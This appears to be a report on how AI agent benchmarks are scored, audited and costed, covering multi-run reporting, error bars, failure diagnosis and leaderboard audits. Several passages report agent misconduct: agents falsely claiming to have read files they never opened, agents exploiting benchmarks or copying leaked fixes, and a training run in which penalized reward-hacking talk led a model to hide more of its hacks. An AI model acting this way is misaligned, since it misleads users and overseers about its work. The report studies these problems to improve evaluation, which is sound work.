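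Several weaknesses recurred across benchmarks. When a request lacked a necessary detail, models tended to invent it rather than ask. Agents could also meet a plan's constraints individually but not all at once. On TravelPlanner, where the task is to produce an itinerary that satisfies many constraints, GPT-4 succeeded in 0.6% of cases, although it met individual constraints far more often. An agent with a 60% chance of meeting each of ten independent constraints would have the same success rate. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and adding an external program to check the plans raised the best result to about 65%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in noticing which constraints a plan broke.

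The synthesis was already partly out of date when it appeared. It gives 61.7% as the best result on WebArena and a little over 50% to 60% for leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, but by June agents had reached 75.7% on WebArena and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. It also cites a 2025 METR finding that models completed fewer than 10% of tasks that take people more than about four hours. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mistakes still have more chances to build up in long tasks, but tasks now have to be much longer before agents usually fail.

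WebStep is more recent, though it compares small models with large ones rather than old with new. When the small agents acted too early, they had skipped a search in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These two models nearly always recognized that they needed to look something up, but they still sometimes acted before they had opened enough pages or read them closely.

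Newer models still leave work incomplete, too. Across Sanayei and colleagues' 100 assistant runs, Claude Opus 4.8 missed roughly 30% of the 2,586 requirements. The requests were open-ended, such as checking a user's subscriptions or preparing a morning briefing, so the agent had to decide when it had done enough.

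## Should benchmarks report more than one score, and what would it cost?

A benchmark could report how agents failed, what each run cost and how often agents repeat their successes. Benchmarks usually still headline only the success rate, partly because it is useful in several ways.

### The case for a single outcome score

Once a task has tests, a computer can grade a run without taking an expert's time. Anyone who has the agent's patch can rerun the tests and should get the same result, whatever they think of the code.

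Outcome-only scoring also lets the agent choose its own method. Dong and colleagues point out that many web tasks have several legitimate routes, and that a good solution may take one the designers didn't foresee. A process measure requires a definition of good work in advance, so it can penalize a valid new method, as *AgentLens* did with 15 repairs.

A single number also ranks agents clearly. Suppose one agent solves 80% of tasks at $3 per run and another solves 76% at $1. Which is better overall depends on whether four more points are worth an extra $2 per run. Extra measures also give developers more figures to choose from when they advertise. If two agents are equally good and a benchmark compares them on five unrelated measures, each has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of leading on at least one. Fixing a headline measure in advance prevents developers from choosing whichever result favors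 their agent as the headline.

Success rates also made rapid progress visible to people who had never read a trajectory. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in a February 2026 article, it still credited the benchmark with providing "a strong signal of capability progress". Ganhotra reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tests and leaked solutions make the exact figures doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 57-point rise.

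These are good reasons to keep the success rate and rank agents by it, but they aren't reasons to leave out other figures.

### Proposals for fuller reporting

The *Key Findings* page of Princeton's reliability tracker recommends that evaluators run each task several times, vary the wording and data formats, and retest at regular intervals to catch any decline in an agent's performance. It accepts moderate reliability in a coding assistant, because a programmer reviews the assistant's work, but recommends requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before a company lets an agent act alone.

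Evaluators who can't afford repeated runs can still publish an error bar. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents compile scientific knowledge about fruit-fly genes, uses a method called bootstrapping. The evaluator draws a new set of genes at random from those already tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from the existing results. After many draws, the spread of the scores gives the error bar. It shows how much the score depends on which genes are in the test, but not which tasks the agent would solve again.

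In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed publishing cost beside accuracy, but benchmark papers have been slow to do so. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the eight agent benchmark papers it examined reported the cost of running the models. Some benchmarks do publish costs, including TheAgentCompany, which gives an average per task.

The same audit gave none of the eight papers full marks for describing the scaffold and environment. Seven gave a partial description but didn't identify the exact software image by its digest, a fingerprint that changes if anything in the image changes. Publishing a digest takes almost no work, though describing a scaffold takes more. Gu divides the scaffold into parts that a developer can change or switch off while keeping the same model, such as memory, context selection, the main loop and the checks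 on the agent's actions. A description that covers these parts and gives a version number would let another team test whether a gain came from the model.

Kirgis and colleagues argue for analysing the logs as well as the scores, and a November 2026 experiment supports them. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the trajectory. The trajectories showed that in two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four-fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such false claims as in runs where they opened every file.

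A record of a run needs more than the agent's messages to be useful later. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents in particle physics, keeps the instructions, the trajectory, the files the agent submitted, the evidence behind the grade and the reason the run ended. If someone finds a mistake in the grader, evaluators can often regrade the saved files without paying for new runs.

Dong and colleagues would add a diagnosis of each failure. They first check whether the verdict was right, then sort the genuine failures into problems of planning, execution and verification. In their sample of failed web and desktop runs, planning and verification problems outnumbered execution mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. A developer who knew only the failure rate might have worked on click accuracy instead of planning and verification.

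### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra's rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", is mainly about the quality of the benchmark itself. The magazine *Communications of the ACM* has accepted his November 2026 article for publication. He wants every published score to come with:

- an account of how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed
- the interface details that the tests require but the instructions don't mention
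- the steps taken to limit leaks
- the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

The second score would be especially useful for SWE-bench Pro, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate it from the published audit. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI reported how many public tasks were broken, but not its verdict on each task. An agent that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. It solved 73% of the sound tasks if all 144 were among the 531 that the agent-assisted review judged sound, and 100% if all 144 were broken. If OpenAI published a list of the broken tasks, others could calculate the exact figure.

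A leak check also needs careful design. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that models identify the right file more often on SWE-bench Verified than on issues from outside the benchmark. Memorization could explain the difference, but so could clearer issues, because people picked the Verified ones for clarity. The paper therefore compares benchmark issues with others from the same repositories, and screens both groups for text that reveals the answer.

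Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. Companies have a good reason to keep the tasks secret, since models can't train on unpublished tasks. But a company could still say how many tasks there are, who reviewed them and how many the reviewers rejected.

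*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark released in November, shows that an audit can also support a leaderboard. Its makers reviewed all 2,912 runs behind the rankings of 14 models and set eight scores to zero because the agents had used exploits. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points, and no ranking changed. They add that finding no exploits of a given kind doesn't prove there were none.

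### What five sweeps would cost

Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks and each run costs $1. One sweep costs $500 and five cost $2,500. Real prices can be much higher:

| Price per run | Basis | One sweep | Five sweeps | One sweep, plus four more runs of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Assumption | $500 | $2,500 | $900 |
| $1.29 | Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified, September 2026 | $645 | $3,225 | $1,161 |
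| $26.54 | Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, November 2026 | $13,270 | $66,350 | $23,886 |

The last price comes from *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page on the website of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. This price is a weighted average over nine quite different tests, so it is only a rough guide to the price of an agent benchmark.

A company launching a major model can easily afford any of these sums. A university group can probably afford five sweeps of one cheap agent, but a leaderboard needs many agents. Five sweeps of 20 agents would cost $64,500 at Opus 5's price, more than the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent on all its runs. At Fable 5.2's price, they would cost $1.3 million. Budgets already affect what researchers publish. *FlyAOC* mentions that BrowserGym, a large evaluation of web agents, lists the tests it left out for lack of money.

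Running a subset of tasks five times costs less than running the full set five times, but the score is less precise for some agents. Five runs of 100 random tasks cost the same as one run of all 500. Of the two imaginary agents that score 70%, agent B has a 70% chance of solving each task, and its standard error is about 2 points with either method. Agent A always solves the same tasks, so repeating them adds no information, and its standard error grows from 2 points to 4.6 because the subset has fewer tasks.

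The last column of the table avoids this problem. The evaluator runs every task once for the headline score, then runs a random 100 of them four more times to measure consistency. At $1 per run, that costs $400 more than a single sweep. Five runs per task still aren't enough to tell whether a two-point gap between agents is real, but they would show whether an agent behaves more like A or like B.

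Benchmarks can report token counts, a description of the scaffold and bootstrapped error bars without any extra runs. Having people read the failures is expensive. *TRAIL* reports that labeling and checking each trajectory took almost two hours, which comes to about $67 at the average US wage. An agent that scores 70% on 500 tasks leaves 150 failures, so diagnosing all of them would cost about $10,000, four times as much as running all 500 tasks five times at $1 per run. A random sample of 30 failures would cost about $2,000. Diagnosis also becomes cheaper as agents improve, since an agent that scores 95% leaves only 25 failures to read.

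### Disputed measures, unreliable judges and gaming

Every diagnosis depends on definitions that reasonable people could dispute. Suppose an agent clicks the same dead button ten times. Under Dong and colleagues' rules, this is a planning failure if the agent can't produce another strategy, but a verification failure if it has a workable plan and doesn't detect that the clicks do nothing, even though the clicks are the same. A combined process score also requires choosing how much weight to give each part. Publishing simple counts, such as steps, tokens and repeated commands, can avoid much of the dispute and let readers decide which matter.

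Automated judges can do much of the reading, but they make mistakes. The two models in Dong and colleagues' review disagreed about the verdict or the kind of failure on almost half of the runs. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work through a conversation with a user, has an audit agent apply 13 checks to the finished runs. These include whether the coding agent copied the human fix from the version history and whether the judge awarded a pass when no trustworthy test had run. A flagged problem makes a score untrustworthy only if it changed the verdict. Even with this help, the audit takes about one person-day per batch.

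Publishing trajectories can be awkward even for researchers who have no reason to withhold them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) comes with compact summaries of its results but not the original logs. Those logs take up about 700 megabytes, roughly the capacity of one CD, so storage can't be a serious obstacle for most benchmarks.

Companies have stronger reasons to withhold trajectories, which may reveal how a commercial scaffold works. Trajectories also contain solutions to the tasks, and Dong and colleagues list the reuse of evaluation logs in training as a form of leakage. An independent auditor could read the trajectories under a confidentiality agreement, and the company could publish them when it retires the tasks. Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company that sells the model, as they often must now.

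Gaming is harder to prevent, because developers may train their models to do well on any measure that affects sales. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google safety report that describes a small training run in which signs of reward hacking in a model's written reasoning were penalized. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A benchmark that penalized unopened files might similarly teach agents to open every file and read one line of each.

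Agents can game outcome scores too, as those that copied leaked repairs showed. But some process measures are harder to game than others. NolanSmyth and colleagues recorded which planted defects an agent found as well as which files it opened, and an agent can't find a defect by opening the file and ignoring its contents. Evaluators can also keep some process checks private, and developers can leave them out of training, so that nobody optimizes for them directly.

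### What late-2026 releases and leaderboards report

Cost and speed now often appear near the score. The "Performance and efficiency" section of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says that the new models produce text up to 30% faster than their predecessors and gives a lower price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

A model with a lower price per token can still be expensive to use. Fable 5.2 has the highest score in Artificial Analysis's main comparison, 65 on the firm's combined index, but also the highest cost per task of the 73 models the firm ranks on cost. At maximum effort, it takes an average of 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for similar models. The firm plots the score against cost, time and output tokens, and draws the Pareto frontier for cost, much as Kapoor and colleagues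 recommended.

Developers and benchmarks are less consistent about repeating runs. Anthropic averaged five trials for the SWE-bench scores of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1. *OWE-Bench* ran each model 208 times over 26 tasks, an average of eight runs per task, and shows 95% intervals on its leaderboard. *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026), in which agents make programs run faster, also gives intervals, but in its current version only GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview have three runs per task, and every other agent has one. The previous version analysed the trajectories of 480 runs, but these came from five agents, while the main results covered 12.

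Developers also disclose some doubts about their own scores. Ganhotra quotes OpenAI's April 2026 note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on SWE-bench Pro. He also quotes a footnote in Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7, according to which the company's memorization checks flagged some problems in three SWE-bench variants. He objects that the companies still report these scores. Such notes are better than no disclosure, but a buyer can't use them to correct a score without knowing which tasks the model may have memorized and how it did on the rest.
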